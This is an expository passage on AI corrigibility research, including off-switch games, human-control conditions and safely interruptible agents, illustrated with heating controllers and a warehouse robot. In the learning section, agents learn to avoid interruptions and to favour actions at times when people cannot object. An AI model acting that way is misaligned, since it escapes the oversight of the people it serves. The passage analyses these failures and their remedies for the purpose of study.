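Questions also use up people's attention. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats that attention as limited and studies when to use it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyzes a case where the person can't see what the AI sees. If the AI asks about safe proposals as well as risky ones, she has to give both the same answer, so she either approves everything or blocks good proposals along with bad ones. People would similarly learn to ignore a thermostat that asked "Is anyone there?"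 every half hour.

### When nobody answers

In the off-switch game, the person always answers. A building controller sends a prompt before turning down the heating because it can't detect whether anyone is in the room, so silence could mean that the room is empty or that the occupant is asleep. If the controller treats silence as a refusal, it never saves energy in an empty room, but treating it as permission would let the room go cold while someone is sleeping there.

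The question therefore works as another occupancy sensor, with its own false negative rate. Suppose a chime sounds before the afternoon setback and 80 percent of the people at home respond. If nobody responds, the probability that someone is home falls from 13 percent to about 3 percent, which is below the threshold. At midnight, a chime too quiet to wake anyone leaves that probability at about 90 percent, while one loud enough to get an answer would wake the household every night.

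Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, identify what is missing. They prove that an agent will not leave a person worse off on average if three conditions hold:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down when she asks.
- **Vigilance:** she asks whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to be worse off if it continues.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down does not itself leave her worse off on average.

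A thermostat with a working dial can satisfy obedience and caution, but a sleeping occupant is not vigilant. Someone in stale air may not be vigilant either if she isn't alerted that the ventilation has dropped. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines an off switch as functional if waiting for a person and receiving an "off" command shuts the agent down. A thermostat dial can meet that definition without protecting a sleeping occupant, because she won't use it while she is asleep.

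Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their conditions require constant supervision. As an alternative, they describe an agent that stops when it needs to, without being told. A thermostat of this kind would have to end a nighttime setback on its own evidence, so it would again need to detect the sleeper.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

Corrections can also teach a learning controller the wrong behavior. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching them from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so a trip outside yields only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner wanted the boxes from outside.

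A heating controller that learns from its savings could come to favor setbacks at times when people can't object. Suppose each afternoon setback saves 30 cents if it runs, but residents cancel half of them before they save anything. Each night setback saves 20 cents, and nobody cancels it because everyone is asleep. The controller would value afternoon setbacks at 15 cents on average and choose night setbacks instead.

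Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behavior. The agent should learn what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning, the method behind ACHE's lighting, can do this because it updates its estimates using the best next action, even if an interruption forced a different one. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually followed, so interruptions distort its estimates. It can be fixed by instead using an action that the agent's own policy would have chosen. The proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every option and that interruptions are not certain at first, though their probability can rise towards 1.

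Mozer wanted ACHE to learn from corrections, and it did, because he charged it a cent for each one. Safe interruptibility, by contrast, assumes that the designer has already written the correct objective, so the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption. In the heating example, a safely interruptible controller would value the afternoon setback at the full 30 cents and leave people cold in the afternoon again, unless its objective counted their discomfort separately.

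The Off-Switch Game treats a correction as evidence of what the person wants. A building controller should learn from some corrections but not others. It should learn nothing when a technician stops the heating to replace a valve, but if a resident turns the heating up after the controller wrongly infers that her room is empty, it should learn that its sensor missed her.

A sleeping person won't interrupt the controller, but Orseau and Armstrong's framework also allows automatic interruptions, such as by software that recognizes that a robot is about to go over a cliff. In a bedroom, the heating could come on whenever the temperature falls to 18 °C, whatever the controller has inferred. They note that always interrupting an agent in a given situation can keep it from finding the best policy. Here the loss is small, since the controller only fails to learn how much energy it would save by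 letting the bedroom fall below 18 °C.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as one at two every morning. An agent should prepare for these as well as accept them. A ban on setbacks between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. would be such an interruption. The controller would have to warm the bedroom before 10, or the sleeper would already be cold when the ban began.
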